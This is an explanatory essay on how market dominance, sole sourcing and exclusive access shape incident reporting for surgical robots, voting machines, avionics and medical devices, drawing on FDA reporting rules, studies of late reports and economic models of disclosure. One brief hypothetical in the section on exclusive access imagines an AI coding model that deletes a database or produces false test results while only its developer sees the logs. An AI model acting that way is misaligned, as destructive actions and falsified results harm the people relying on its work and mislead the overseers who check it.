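# How single-vendor dominance shapes incident reporting and safety evidence in high-stakes technologies

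## Dominant vendors, incident reports and safety evidence

Very few companies make surgical robots, voting machines and cockpit electronics, and a fault in one of these products can kill someone or put an election in doubt. People outside those companies learn of faults mainly through reports. A hospital tells the manufacturer or a regulator that an instrument broke during an operation, an airline logs that a display went blank, or a county clerk phones the vendor about a problem on election night. Regulators, buyers and courts later judge the product based on the reports that end up in records they can read.

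The share of failures that gets reported depends on the law, on habit and on who fears a lawsuit, and it may also depend on how many companies sell the product. A dominant vendor may be well placed to keep failures from becoming public, but it may also be the only party that hears of enough failures to notice a pattern. Both possibilities now matter for the most capable AI models as well as for older machines. Testing either one requires being clear about what "monopoly" means, because the word can cover at least three situations.

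### Dominance, sole source and exclusive access

A vendor has market dominance when its customers have no practical alternative to it. The usual signs are a very high market share and high switching costs. The da Vinci surgical robot, which a surgeon controls from a console to move instruments inserted through small incisions, shows both. When Intuitive Surgical launched it in 1998, it was the only robot of its kind in the United States. In *Surgical Instrument Service Company, Inc. v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (2026), a repair firm's antitrust appeal, the Ninth Circuit recounted trial evidence that Intuitive holds more than 99% of the US market for robots used in minimally invasive soft-tissue surgery. Intuitive has over 5,000 robots installed, while its rivals have a few dozen between them. The 99% figure came from the repair firm's own expert, and no jury has decided the point. But the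 installed numbers support it, since rivals would need more than about 50 robots to bring Intuitive's share below 99%.

A hospital that disliked Intuitive could not easily do without its surgical robot, the da Vinci. Medical schools train surgeons on the da Vinci, hospitals need one to recruit those surgeons, and the older hand-held keyhole instruments are inadequate for certain cancer operations. Intuitive also has 100% of the market for the instruments that attach to the robot's arms.

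A vendor can have locked-in customers without a dominant market share. The Ninth Circuit judges cited a 1992 case in which the US Supreme Court accepted that Kodak might have power over people who already owned its photocopiers, because changing brands would cost them too much, even though Kodak faced competition whenever it sold a new machine.

A sole source is the only approved supplier of one component for one product, however many suppliers the wider market has. The standard example is an avionics unit (a piece of an aircraft's electronics) that regulators have approved for one aircraft type. Aircraft makers' buying process tends to create sole sources. The European Commission's *Case M.8658* (2018), a review of a merger between two aerospace suppliers, describes how an aircraft maker asks several firms for information, then for proposals, cuts the list to a few finalists and chooses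 among their best and final offers. Rivals compete hard at this stage, but the winner's contract often runs for the life of the aircraft programme.

Airlines choose some equipment themselves, about two years before delivery, so two airlines can fly the same aircraft type with different suppliers' units. However, Aviation Today (2012) reported that Boeing had selected Rockwell Collins to provide the main cockpit displays of the 737 MAX as standard equipment. An airline taking delivery has no say in who supplies standard equipment, though the supplier is not quite a sole source, since Boeing could in principle approve another later.

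Exclusive access means that only one organisation can observe how a product behaves in use, and it does not depend on sales. For example, an AI developer might train a model and let only its own staff run it to write code. The model has no market share because nobody sells it. Yet if it deletes a database or produces false test results, all the witnesses work for the developer, which also holds all the logs.

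A vendor's share of sales does not determine who can see its product fail. Intuitive has a 99% share, but the surgeon, nurses and anaesthetist in a da Vinci operation are not its employees, and the patient will notice if something went badly wrong. Similarly, pilots and mechanics can see failures in a cockpit display that has only one supplier.

### Who sells the machines

Three vendors supply most American voting machines: Election Systems & Software (ES&S), Hart InterCivic, and Liberty Vote, which was called Dominion until October 2025. *The Price of Voting* (Caulfield, Coopersmith and colleagues, 2021) put their combined market share at 88.8%, measured by registered voters. An earlier study from the same University of Pennsylvania group had put it at 92%, using 2014 figures. Much of the drop comes from Los Angeles County's switch from ES&S to Smartmatic.

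Figures for individual vendors are less reliable. ES&S told ProPublica in 2019 that it controlled around 50% of the market, while Fortune (2018) had reported the company's own figure as about 60%. ProPublica's figures for ES&S, Dominion and Hart add up to 95%, well above 88.8%, so these estimates cannot all rest on the same count. In 2009 ES&S bought Diebold's voting business, which raised its market share to about 70%. The Justice Department then made it sell the unit, which Dominion bought in 2010.

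| Vendor | Share of the US market, 2019 estimate | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| ES&S | about 50% | M-One Capital (formerly McCarthy Group) and ES&S managers |
| Liberty Vote (formerly Dominion) | about 30% | Scott Leiendecker |
| Hart InterCivic | about 15% | Enlightenment Capital and other investors |

The information on ES&S's ownership comes from its *Company Overview*. The Washington Examiner's *Chairman of major voting machine firm faces scrutiny for partisan political donations* gives 2020 as the year Enlightenment acquired Hart, though Hart describes Enlightenment as one of several investors. Leiendecker, a former Republican election official from St. Louis, bought Dominion for an undisclosed sum. According to Votebeat's *What's next for Liberty Vote, the company formerly known as Dominion?* (2026), Dominion's equipment served more than a quarter of registered voters in November 2024, second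 only to ES&S. Leiendecker also owns KNOWiNK, the leading maker of the electronic pollbooks used to check voters in. The sale left three big voting machine vendors, but Leiendecker now has a large business in both checking voters in and counting their ballots.

National market shares understate how tied a single county is to its vendor. EconoFact's *Election Infrastructure and the Market for Voting Technology* (2020) explains that counties and states often sign contracts for ten or fifteen years, and that switching vendors means replacing everything because one vendor's equipment does not work with another's. Johnson County, Indiana, dropped ES&S after trouble in the 2018 election and paid more than $1.5 million for replacement equipment. Counties have three large vendors to choose from when they sign, and a new vendor would need federal certification, which can take two years or more and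 cost over $1 million per system.

Avionics has a handful of large suppliers and no single dominant one. Honeywell Aerospace is among the biggest. Honeywell (2026), which was preparing to spin the business off on 29 June 2026, reported that it had more than $17 billion in revenue in 2025 and that its equipment was on virtually every commercial and defence aircraft platform. Another large supplier is Collins Aerospace, now part of RTX, which grew out of the merger of UTC and Rockwell Collins that the European Commission examined in 2018. *UTC, Rockwell Collins Merger Gets EC Approval* (AIN, 2018) reported that the Commission had concerns about four product areas (stabiliser actuators, certain pilot controls, wing ice protection and oxygen systems) and found enough competition elsewhere. That finding concerns competition for new business, whereas an airline whose aircraft are already flying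 often has one supplier for each function.

### What counts as evidence

An incident report is a record of a harm, malfunction or near miss sent to a regulator, a database or the vendor. For medical devices, it is usually called an adverse-event report. A hospital learns from other hospitals' reports that its broken instrument was not an isolated case, and regulators need the reports to decide on recalls. An injured patient also has a stake in whether the same thing had already happened to someone else. Not every industry has a duty to report. EconoFact, citing the Brennan Center for Justice, noted in 2020 that American election vendors did not have to report security breaches.

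To estimate risk from incident reports, the number of incidents must be divided by the number of uses, such as operations, flights, ballots or model runs. Suppose one surgical robot has 200 reports against it and a rival has 10. If surgeons did a million operations with the first and 10,000 with the second, the rival's rate of reported incidents is five times as high. Patients need this rate to decide whether to consent, hospitals need it to choose between machines, and regulators need it to tell a bad product from a popular one.

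Even a rate can mislead, because many incidents never become public. The reporting share is the fraction that do, and it enters the arithmetic directly:

public reports per use = incidents per use × reporting share

Someone who sees only the publicly reported failure rate cannot tell a safe product from one whose failures mostly go unreported. If a product fails once in 1,000 uses and a tenth of its failures become public, the record shows one failure in 10,000 uses. A product that fails a tenth as often, and whose failures all become public, has the same record.

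Independent evidence, the check on all this, means safety findings by people whom the vendor does not pay, select or edit, and who can get the data they need. This definition is stricter than ordinary usage. In its *FAQs*, ES&S lists tests by federally accredited laboratories, which go through more than 3 million lines of source code, and "independent" security tests by researchers whom the company engages. Those researchers may be excellent, but their findings do not qualify because ES&S picks them. The laboratories are a mixed case because a federal agency accredits them but the vendor pays for certification. A hand count of paper ballots by election officials clearly qualifies, at least as evidence about who won.

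Testers outside the vendor can also have a commercial interest in the result. Intuitive fits each da Vinci instrument with a counter that disables it after a set number of uses, typically ten, and tested safety only up to that number. Intuitive says the limit reflects engineering and patient safety. Rebotix, which had worked out how to reset the counter and wanted to sell resets, ran a representative sample through 29 uses and reported no degradation. Its commercial interest is a reason for some suspicion, but its testing covered uses 11 to 29, which Intuitive's did not.

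Hospitals can use findings like these when negotiating with a vendor, and regulators can compare them with what the vendor submitted. Patients cannot test anything themselves, so they depend on the hospital or the regulator having done so.

### Two claims about dominance

The suppression claim is that dominance lowers the reporting share. As an argument it runs:

1. The vendor knows more than anyone else about how its product fails.
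2. The vendor gains when failures stay out of public view, since publicity brings lawsuits, recalls and lost sales.
3. A dominant vendor has no rival with the means and the motive to expose its failures.
4. A dominant vendor's customers cannot leave, so the ones who know about failures have little leverage, and may need the vendor for repairs.
5. So fewer failures become public than would if several vendors shared the market.

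Premises 1 and 2 are true of nearly every manufacturer, including those with many competitors, so any effect of dominance must come from premises 3 and 4.

Dominion's recent history is decent evidence for premise 2. After the 2020 election, Donald Trump and his allies alleged that its machines had deleted or switched votes. No evidence for this emerged, and Fox News settled the company's defamation claim for $787 million. Even so, Dominion said the allegations had hurt its business, some places cancelled their contracts, and its former chief executive spoke of a "death spiral". If false reports of failure can do such damage, a vendor has good reason to fear true ones. But Dominion's customers could leave because there were other vendors. A vendor with no rivals has fewer sales to lose from bad news. Premise 4 therefore weakens premise 2, and the argument needs some other harm from publicity,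 such as lawsuits or a regulator's attention, to explain why a dominant vendor would keep quiet.

The argument also has an unstated premise, that the law lets the vendor choose whether to report. If a manufacturer must report every serious injury and somebody checks, its motives matter much less. The argument is much stronger when the vendor has exclusive access, because then only the vendor knows about incidents, and rivals that cannot observe the product cannot expose its problems, however many rivals there are.

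The opposing claim is that dominance makes rare failures easier to detect because it gathers the data in one place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault occurs once in 50,000 operations and that a hospital does 200 robotic operations a year. The hospital would wait 250 years on average for a single case, and would probably take it for a fluke. A vendor with 5,000 robots, each doing 200 operations a year, would see about 20 of these faults annually, which may be enough to trace them to a part. If five makers with five designs split those million operations equally, an equally rare fault in any one design would turn up only about four times a year. The same reasoning applies to voting machines. Thousands of counties and towns each see their own equipment in use on a few days a year, while a vendor with half the market can compare problems across all of its customers.

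The arithmetic guarantees only that the cases exist. For them to improve safety, customers have to tell the vendor what happened, someone there has to add the cases up, and the company then has to fix the fault or warn people. Pooling also doesn't strictly require a dominant vendor, since a public database can collect reports from five makers if the makers and their customers send them in.

Both claims can be true of the same company, since a dominant vendor could easily learn a great deal through pooling and publish little of it. But they predict different outcomes. If pooling works in the public's favour, a dominant vendor should fix rare faults sooner than a small one would, even where public reports are scarce. If suppression has the stronger effect, products with faults the vendor already knows about should stay in use for longer, and outsiders should learn of those faults more often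 from lawsuits, leaks and inspections than from the vendor's own reports.

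## From harm to public report: how underreporting arises

A dominant vendor can hold back only the reports it handles, so it matters who handles the information between the harm and the public report. In the United States, harm from a medical device becomes a public report in five steps. Someone notices the harm, someone connects it to the device, the hospital tells the manufacturer, the manufacturer files a report with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the FDA publishes it in MAUDE, its database of device reports. The rules for the last three steps are in Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR Part 803).

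### One injury, five steps

Suppose a hospital patient is getting a strong painkiller through an infusion pump, a machine that pushes a drug into a vein at a set rate. One night the pump runs too fast, and the patient almost stops breathing before doctors revive her.

The staff could hardly miss this. If the pump had run only slightly fast, she might have been drowsy for a day, and nobody would have considered that an injury.

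Connecting the harm to the pump is harder. Strong painkillers can slow a patient's breathing even at ordinary doses, and a nurse who finds the wrong rate on the pump may conclude that she mistyped it. The event would still be reportable, because under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), a device has "caused or contributed" to an injury if it may have been a factor, and user error counts along with faulty design and poor labelling. A nurse who blames herself may not know this, or may prefer to keep quiet.

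According to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, the hospital has ten work days to act once one of its doctors or nurses has the information, and its duty depends on how badly the patient was harmed. If she had died, the hospital would have to tell both the FDA and the manufacturer. Because she survived a serious injury, it has to tell only the manufacturer, and the FDA learns of the case from the hospital's yearly summary. If the nurse had caught the fault before any drug went in, the hospital would not have to tell anyone, although the same pump could kill the next patient. A doctor's or dentist's office would not have to report even a death.

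| Who | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction only | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, nursing home or outpatient facility | FDA and manufacturer | Manufacturer (FDA if the manufacturer is unknown) | No duty | 10 work days |
| Importer | FDA and manufacturer | FDA and manufacturer | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | FDA | FDA | FDA, if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure | 30 calendar days, or 5 work days if urgent |
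| Individual doctor, nurse or patient | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | None |

The manufacturer has the widest duty. Under the federal rules (eCFR, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*), it has 30 days to report an event after learning of it "from any source". It must also investigate the cause and ask the hospital for missing details. If the fault calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public, the company has five work days to report.

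A manufacturer does not have to report an injury if it has information that would lead a qualified person to reasonably conclude that the device did not cause or contribute to it. Doctors, nurses, risk managers and biomedical engineers all qualify, and the rule does not exclude the company's own staff. The company must keep its reasoning on file, where FDA staff can read it but the public cannot. To make companies less afraid to file, the rule also provides that a report is not an admission that the device was at fault.

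Before publishing a report, the FDA removes trade secrets, the patient's personal details and, in nearly all cases, the hospital's name. Someone who finds ten similar reports in MAUDE therefore cannot easily tell whether they came from ten hospitals or one. One entry can also stand for many events, because the FDA lets some manufacturers file summary reports. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study in which 11% of summary reports wrongly gave the number of events as one, leaving out nearly 12,000 events.

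When a patient survives a serious injury, the manufacturer is usually the only party that must send the FDA an individual report about it. Schneider (2025), in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*, puts manufacturers' share of MAUDE reports at over 95%. The law routes reports from hospitals to the public through the manufacturer, whatever its market share, so an injury during a da Vinci operation follows the same route as one from an infusion pump with several competitors.

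When earlier steps have already lost most injuries, a manufacturer can do little to reduce underreporting just by filing properly, but a dishonest one can make it much worse by withholding reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff notice 90% of the injuries from a pump and connect 60% of those to the pump, that hospitals pass on half of the injuries they connect, and that the manufacturer files 80% of the reports it receives. The reporting share is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 22%. If the manufacturer filed everything, the share would rise only to 27%. If it filed nothing, the share would fall almost to zero, leaving only deaths that hospitals reported themselves and voluntary reports from doctors or patients.

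### What a count of reports can show

The earlier formula gave public reports per use. Multiplying it by the number of uses gives the total:

R = N × h × s

R is the number of reports, N is the number of uses, h is the harm rate (the fraction of uses that end in a reportable harm), and s is the reporting share. Of these, MAUDE provides only R.

The same 500 public reports after 1,000,000 uses of a single vendor's product can reflect different rates of harm. If half of all harms lead to a report, there were 1,000 harms, and the product harmed patients in 0.1% of uses. If only 5% do, there were 10,000 harms, and the rate is 1%.

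A rise in reports is just as ambiguous. Here is the second case again, with one thing changed at a time and then two things at once:

| What changed | Uses (N) | Harm rate (h) | Reporting share (s) | Reports (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000,000 | 1% | 5% | 500 |
| Use doubled | 2,000,000 | 1% | 5% | 1,000 |
| Harm rate doubled | 1,000,000 | 2% | 5% | 1,000 |
| Reporting share doubled | 1,000,000 | 1% | 10% | 1,000 |
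| Harm rate doubled, reporting share halved | 1,000,000 | 2% | 2.5% | 500 |

The number of reports can double because the product became more dangerous, because it became more widely used, or because hospitals got better at reporting incidents. In the last row, which is the worrying case for the suppression claim, the product has become twice as dangerous but the number of reports has not changed.

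In *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the FDA warns against using the reports to estimate rates, follow rates over time or compare devices. Its reasons include underreporting (s) and the lack of information on how often a device is used (N). It adds that the device's role in causing the event has not been verified in every report. But the formula treats each report as one real harm, so R can also be too high.

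Knowing N would help, and a vendor often has a fair idea of it from its sales and service records, but it would not separate h from s. A comparison with a rival product helps outsiders only if hospitals report faults in both products about equally often. Separating h from s for a single product requires a count of harms that does not depend on anyone's decision to report, such as one from researchers' reviews of patients' medical records.

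### How small the reporting share might be

Good measurements of s for medical devices are hard to find, and the figures in circulation are weaker than they look. Dhruva, Kesselheim and colleagues (2024) write in the background section of *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices* that as few as 3% of adverse events may reach the FDA. In the example above, that would mean the product harms about 1.7% of patients. Dhruva and colleagues did not measure the 3% themselves, and appear to have taken it from a two-page 2023 article by Rathi, Ross and Redberg about the identifying codes on devices, which is an unlikely place for an original measurement. The wording "as few as" and "may" also makes it the low end of a range with no high end given. Multiplying a MAUDE count by 33 on this basis would be a mistake.

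Dhruva and colleagues also cite a finding by the inspector general of the US health department that hospital staff did not report 86% of events to their hospitals' own incident systems. This is better evidence, because somebody must have counted the events separately to know that reports were missing. However, it covers harm to patients in general, and device failures may be easier or harder to spot than falls and infections. It also concerns hospitals' internal systems, which a case may have to pass through before the manufacturer hears of it. If device injuries went unreported at the same rate, and manufacturers heard only of those in the internal systems, s could not exceed 14% even if manufacturers reported every injury they heard of, but neither condition is known to hold.

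A survey by Dhruva and colleagues shows why so many harms go unreported at the first step. Between October 2021 and September 2022, they wrote to a random national sample of internists, cardiologists and oncologists, and 509 answered, a response rate of 39%. They asked about half of them how likely they were to report an adverse event probably related to a drug or device, and the other half how likely the average physician in their specialty was to do so.

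| Very or somewhat likely to report to | Answering for themselves | Answering for the average physician |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA | 67% | 49% |
| The manufacturer | 62% | 47% |
| Their health system | 85% | 74% |

Doctors' actual reporting rate is probably well below 67%. Only 33% said they were *very* likely to report to the FDA, and only 9% said the same of the average physician. People tend to rate their own conduct above their colleagues', and doctors who answer a survey about reporting are probably more inclined to report than those who ignore it. The 86% figure for hospital systems suggests how large the gap is between what doctors say and what they do.

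Among the doctors answering for themselves, 68% gave not knowing how to report as a possible reason for not reporting, 68% gave lack of time, and 55% gave not knowing that they should report. Only 13% felt that reporting was not their duty. Reporting to the FDA is in fact voluntary for individual doctors. But the law treats a hospital as knowing whatever its doctors know, so a doctor who keeps quiet about a serious injury can unknowingly put the hospital in breach of its own duty to report.

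Ignorance and lack of time would reduce reporting no matter how many companies sold the device. But the survey can't rule out vendor influence on doctors. It offered five reasons to choose from, and none was fear of a lawsuit or of upsetting a supplier. It also left out surgeons, who use the robots and staplers, and it asked about drugs and devices together. Dhruva and colleagues note that device companies' representatives may be present during operations. If a representative sees something go wrong, the company knows about it, and its 30 days to report start whether or not the surgeon says anything.

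Evidence from outside the United States is similar. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* (Bhosale, Valipay and colleagues, 2026) combined 19 surveys of health workers, nearly all of them in Indian hospitals. About 94% agreed that reporting improves patient safety. About 45% had come across an adverse event involving a device, and 17% had ever reported one. Dividing the 17% by the 45% suggests that roughly four in ten of the workers who had come across an event had reported at least one. The share of events reported is probably lower, because someone who came across ten events and reported one counts as a reporter.

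### Late reports from manufacturers

Manufacturers' own part in all this is easier to study, because each report should carry the date on which the company learned of the event. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, compared that date with the date on which the FDA received the report. They took every initial manufacturer report that reached MAUDE from September 2019 to December 2022, about 4.4 million from 3,028 manufacturers. The results, as BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* sets them out, were these:

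| Time from company's knowledge to FDA receipt | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days or less | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid dates | 685,094 | 15.5% |

Of the reports with valid dates, 600,497 (16%) are known to have missed the deadline. Two-thirds of these arrived more than six months after the company learned of the event, which is hard to attribute to a brief administrative delay. BMJ Group's headline claim that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline is too strong, because it includes 685,094 reports without usable dates, some of which may have been on time.

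By the study's counts, 7% of death reports were late, compared with 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports. Hospitals must report deaths directly to the FDA, so a manufacturer that delays a death report risks the FDA already having the hospital's report. That may explain part of the difference, though companies may also deal with deaths first. Late reports were more common for the riskiest class of device (22.4% of those with valid dates) than for the least risky (6.9%).

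Late reports also came in batches. One glucose monitor, a device that tracks a diabetic patient's blood sugar, accounted for about 42,000 late reports, or 7% of the total. Its maker had been steadily filing reports on time, then filed all the late ones in the month of a recall. In an interview with the Association of Health Care Journalists (AHCJ), Everhart said this pattern suggested companies "might be sitting on this information, maybe not in a nefarious way". The researchers acknowledge that fact-checking could explain some delays, but the rule sets the same deadline whatever the reason.

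Becton Dickinson (25.2%), Medtronic (19.5%) and Dentsply (10.1%) together sent 54.8% of the late reports. Becton Dickinson, whose infusion pumps headed the list of late devices, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that after an inspection in March 2020 it had reviewed 2 million service records dating from 2018 and filed reports on what it found. The company said that these were not customer complaints it had held back, and that it has since improved its computer and quality systems.

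This explanation is plausible, but it excuses the company's motives more than its conduct. A manufacturer is considered aware of an event as soon as any employee has information that reasonably suggests one. If a technician's service note described a dangerous fault, the 30 days would have started with the note, and the company would have missed the deadline because nobody was reading the notes. The explanation also exposes a weakness in the ranking, because the study could count only reports that eventually arrived. A company that never searched its old records would look better than Becton Dickinson. Becton Dickinson's review probably increased the share of its pump events that were reported, but it also put the company at the top of a list of offenders.

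The dates in MAUDE also cannot show reports that a company has still not filed. According to MedTech Dive, Philips recalled more than 15 million sleep apnoea machines and ventilators in 2021 because foam inside them was breaking down, and reporters at the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica found that the company had built up thousands of adverse-event reports before it notified the FDA. Anyone measuring lateness before that notice would have missed all of these reports.

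### Dominant or merely large

Three of 3,028 companies sent more than half of the late reports, but this is weak support for the suppression claim. Everhart and colleagues ranked companies by the number of late reports, and a company that sells more devices will have more reports of every kind, including late ones.

Abbott and Dexcom sell competing glucose monitors, and both companies' monitors are near the top of the list of devices with late reports. Competition was evidently not enough to make either company report on time, though dominance could still make reporting worse in other markets.

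Medical Device Network puts the average late rate across manufacturers at 23.4%, counting each company equally, but only 16% of all reports with valid dates were late. The company average is higher because manufacturers that file few reports tend to be late more often than those that file many, which counts against blaming size itself for late reporting. Small firms may have no staff who handle reporting full-time.

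The three companies were certainly large, but it remains open whether any of them dominated the market for the devices it reported on late. A proper test would compare each device's late-reporting rate with its market share, since a company like Medtronic sells many kinds of device and may lead in one market and trail in another. Everhart (2025), in *Data and Code for "Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers"*, posted the files needed to rebuild the study, but a researcher would have to add the market shares.

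### A new database for the same reports

On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single public site for reports on drugs, vaccines, devices and the other products it regulates. MAUDE was due to move into it in May, but it is unclear whether the move is complete. *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (Chen, 2026), a consultant's guide dated 4 June, describes MAUDE as already replaced, but the FDA's own page still described it as a working database that month. The agency's public data feed, openFDA, still carried device reports in an update of 29 September.

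The new system should be more convenient for outsiders. MAUDE's search page covers ten years and gets new reports once a month, while the FDA promises to publish in real time. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), expects that device users will be able to search back to 1986 and draw charts, if the device section works like the one for drugs. The firm also warns its corporate readers that outsiders may misread the data. The worry is self-interested but fair, because users could easily chart one device's reports against another's while ignoring N and s.

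Reporting duties have not changed, as Morgan Lewis confirms, although some of the codes manufacturers use in their reports have. Real-time publication can remove the few weeks that a report used to wait for the monthly update, but it does not help when a manufacturer sends a report six months late or a nurse never connects an injury to the pump.

Everhart and colleagues propose changes to earlier steps in the reporting process. The FDA could use its existing penalties, up to seizure and criminal prosecution, and regularly publish a list of the worst late filers. It could also stop accepting electronic reports that lack the date on which the company learned of the event. Their most ambitious proposal is to record each device's identifying code in insurance claims and electronic health records. Researchers could then count how many patients had a given pump and how many of them were harmed,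 including those whose injuries nobody reported.

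## The incentive to disclose with one seller and with several

Reporting rules make most sense if companies would otherwise keep bad news to themselves. Economists have argued that, under certain conditions, even a company with no competitors would disclose it voluntarily. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, published versions of this argument. Economists call it unravelling because staying silent stops being worthwhile for companies at one quality level after another, starting with the highest.

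### Why silence can give a seller away

A company offers a hospital an infusion pump that may be good, middling or bad. The company knows which, but the hospital knows only that each is equally likely. A good pump is worth $9,000 to the hospital, a middling one $6,000 and a bad one $3,000. The company can prove the pump's quality for free or say nothing, but it cannot lie, because the hospital could check any claim.

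1. If companies always kept quiet, the hospital would pay the average, $6,000, for a pump it knew nothing about. A company with a good pump would do better to prove it and collect $9,000.
2. The hospital can work this out, so it concludes that a silent company does not have a good pump. A middling or bad pump is worth $4,500 on average. A company with a middling pump would therefore prove it and collect $6,000.
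3. Only a company with a bad pump is left with no reason to speak. The hospital realises this too and offers $3,000.

So the company with the bad pump gets $3,000 whether or not it discloses the pump's quality, and the hospital learns that the pump is bad either way. The same reasoning works with more quality levels but takes more steps. In Grossman's example, a seller has a box that could hold 100 apples and truthfully states that it contains at least six. It must contain exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said at least seven.

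The three kinds of pump could all come from one company. Grossman thought the result fairly obvious where new sellers can enter the market freely, and spent most of the paper on a seller with no competitors. That seller also loses money by staying quiet, because the buyer assumes the worst and offers less. If the argument holds, a 99% market share does not by itself make a company secretive, and hospitals do not need a rival vendor to expose the bad pump.

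### What the hospital has to know and be able to do

The argument holds only if disclosure costs the seller nothing and buyers know the seller has the information, can verify what it discloses, and can act on what they learn.

In the pump example, the hospital knows that the company knows the pump's quality. With incidents, the hospital often cannot be sure what the vendor knows. A vendor that has never mentioned a software fault may have received no complaints about one, so a vendor that has received complaints can stay silent and be mistaken for one that has not. Dominance may help buyers here, because a hospital can reasonably assume that a vendor with 5,000 robots has heard of any common fault, whereas a small vendor can plausibly claim ignorance.

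Buyers can easily check the weight of a diamond, another of Grossman's examples, but they can't easily check a claim that no customer has reported a serious malfunction. Grossman proposes a warranty for claims that buyers cannot check. If both sides can see when a product breaks down, the seller can promise to pay for breakdowns, and buyers will doubt the reliability of a product sold with less than full cover. But a hospital can claim on a warranty only if its staff connect the harm to the device.

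Buyers also have limited time. Milgrom found that when a buyer can take in only some of the facts a salesman holds, the salesman shows the most favourable ones. A hospital purchasing committee with an afternoon to review a vendor's safety record is in much the same position. Not all buyers are suspicious of silence, either. Dearden, Goldbaum and colleagues found that when buyers misjudge what silence means, companies may disclose only part of what they know, even if disclosure is free.

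Lock-in weakens Grossman's argument for voluntary disclosure more than market share does. Grossman's buyer always has a next best option, even if it is only to go without. A hospital that could fall back on hand-held keyhole instruments will pay less for a surgical robot it distrusts, so a monopolist that stays silent loses money. But a hospital that has already bought the robot, trained its surgeons and signed a fixed-price service contract may carry on as before when it hears bad news. The vendor then earns the same whether or not it discloses the news, so any cost of disclosure, such as a lawsuit, is enough to keep it quiet. The Ninth Circuit similarly remarked in the Intuitive case that information makes no difference to customers without alternatives.

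Grossman concluded that laws forcing sellers to disclose are unnecessary where disclosure is free. Such laws can also do harm, since sellers who fear lawsuits may overwhelm buyers with irrelevant facts. But Grossman urged "extreme caution" about applying this conclusion where disclosure is costly. Incident reporting is costly because each report can lead to a lawsuit or an inspection.

### Parties with opposed interests

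If buyers are less shrewd, someone else may have to bring out the facts. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when competition between informed parties does this for a decision-maker. A decision-maker who knows which facts matter and what each party wants may not need competition, as in the pump example. If the decision-maker lacks that knowledge, competition is not generally enough. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, the decision-maker can manage with much less knowledge and suspicion, or even none.

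Opposed interests bring out information because every relevant fact helps somebody. Suppose two companies are competing for a hospital's only pump contract. If one company's pump overheats, its rival gains by proving it, so the hospital can learn of the problem without knowing to ask. With only one company, a hospital that never thinks to ask may never find out.

Companies in the same industry can share an interest in keeping a safety problem quiet. If news of one company's overheating pump would make hospitals distrust every pump, a rival may prefer not to report it. *Rivalry information acquisition and disclosure* examines why competitors in several scandals did not report each other's bad practices. The incentive to disclose also depends on whether the products compete, because a rival pump maker can win the customers that a disgraced company loses, while a company that makes tubing for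 the pump would lose business too.

A dominant vendor with no rivals may still have opponents outside the product's market who have a motive to find faults. Rebotix, which wanted to sell resets for da Vinci instruments, had such a motive, as do injured patients' lawyers. To find faults, these opponents usually need access to the product or to the vendor's records.

Kartik, Lee and Suen found in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* that a decision-maker can be worse off with a larger number of informed parties if disclosing a verifiable fact is costly, because each party may disclose less when it expects others to disclose. If hiding or falsifying facts is costly instead, the parties can lead one another to disclose more. This suggests that penalties for withholding reports should do more good in a market with several informed companies than in one with a single vendor.

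### Secret settlements and safety

A company can also pay people to keep quiet about its failures. *Secrecy and Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2005) models a company with no competitors that settles injury claims out of court over two periods.

In the first period, the company buys a production technology without knowing how safe the product will be. Customers don't know either, so the price reflects average safety. Every injured customer complains to the company, which settles only with those who can prove that the product caused the injury. Only the company sees all the complaints, so only it can work out how safe the product is.

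In the second period the company either keeps the technology or buys a new one, again of unknown safety. If it has committed itself to open settlements, customers know how safe the existing product is and will pay less for a dangerous one. Between lower prices and settlements, the company bears the whole cost of injuries, and it replaces the technology when the product's safety is below

μ − t / (N × L)

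Safety here is the probability that a customer uses the product without injury. The average safety of a new technology is μ, its cost is t, N is the number of customers, and L is the total cost of an injury, including the cost of settling. If a new technology costs $2 million and is safe for 99.5% of customers on average, and the company has 100,000 customers and a cost of $10,000 per injury, the company replaces any technology less than 99.3% safe.

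Confidential settlements prevent injured customers from sharing information, so fewer of them can prove their cases. The company then has fewer cases to settle, which lowers L. When L is $8,000 per injury, the threshold falls to 99.25%, and the company will keep a product that injures up to 750 customers rather than 700.

Customers in the second period also no longer know how safe the existing product is, and have to judge it by its price. A company with a safer product can convince them of its safety by charging a high price and accepting lower sales, because it has another profitable use for its spare capacity. Safer products then make up less of what people buy, so the average safety of products sold is lower than under openness and can even fall from one period to the next.

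Secrecy can reduce a company's profit, because wary customers may buy less. If an auditor can cheaply confirm that a company settles openly, the company may prefer openness. But this incentive depends on customers being able to buy less, which is hard for those who are locked in. The model also assumes that every injured customer complains, which is far from true of medical devices. It includes only one company, so it cannot show whether a rival would make settlements more open.

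### How competition can reduce disclosure

In several models, competing companies disclose less than a monopolist would. In *Quality Disclosure and Competition* (Levin, Peck and Ye, 2009), two companies sell products that suit different tastes, and each must pay to disclose its quality. A company discloses only if its quality is above some cutoff, and the cutoff is lower when the two form a cartel than when they compete. A 2005 working version of the paper compared competing companies with a monopoly and got the same result.

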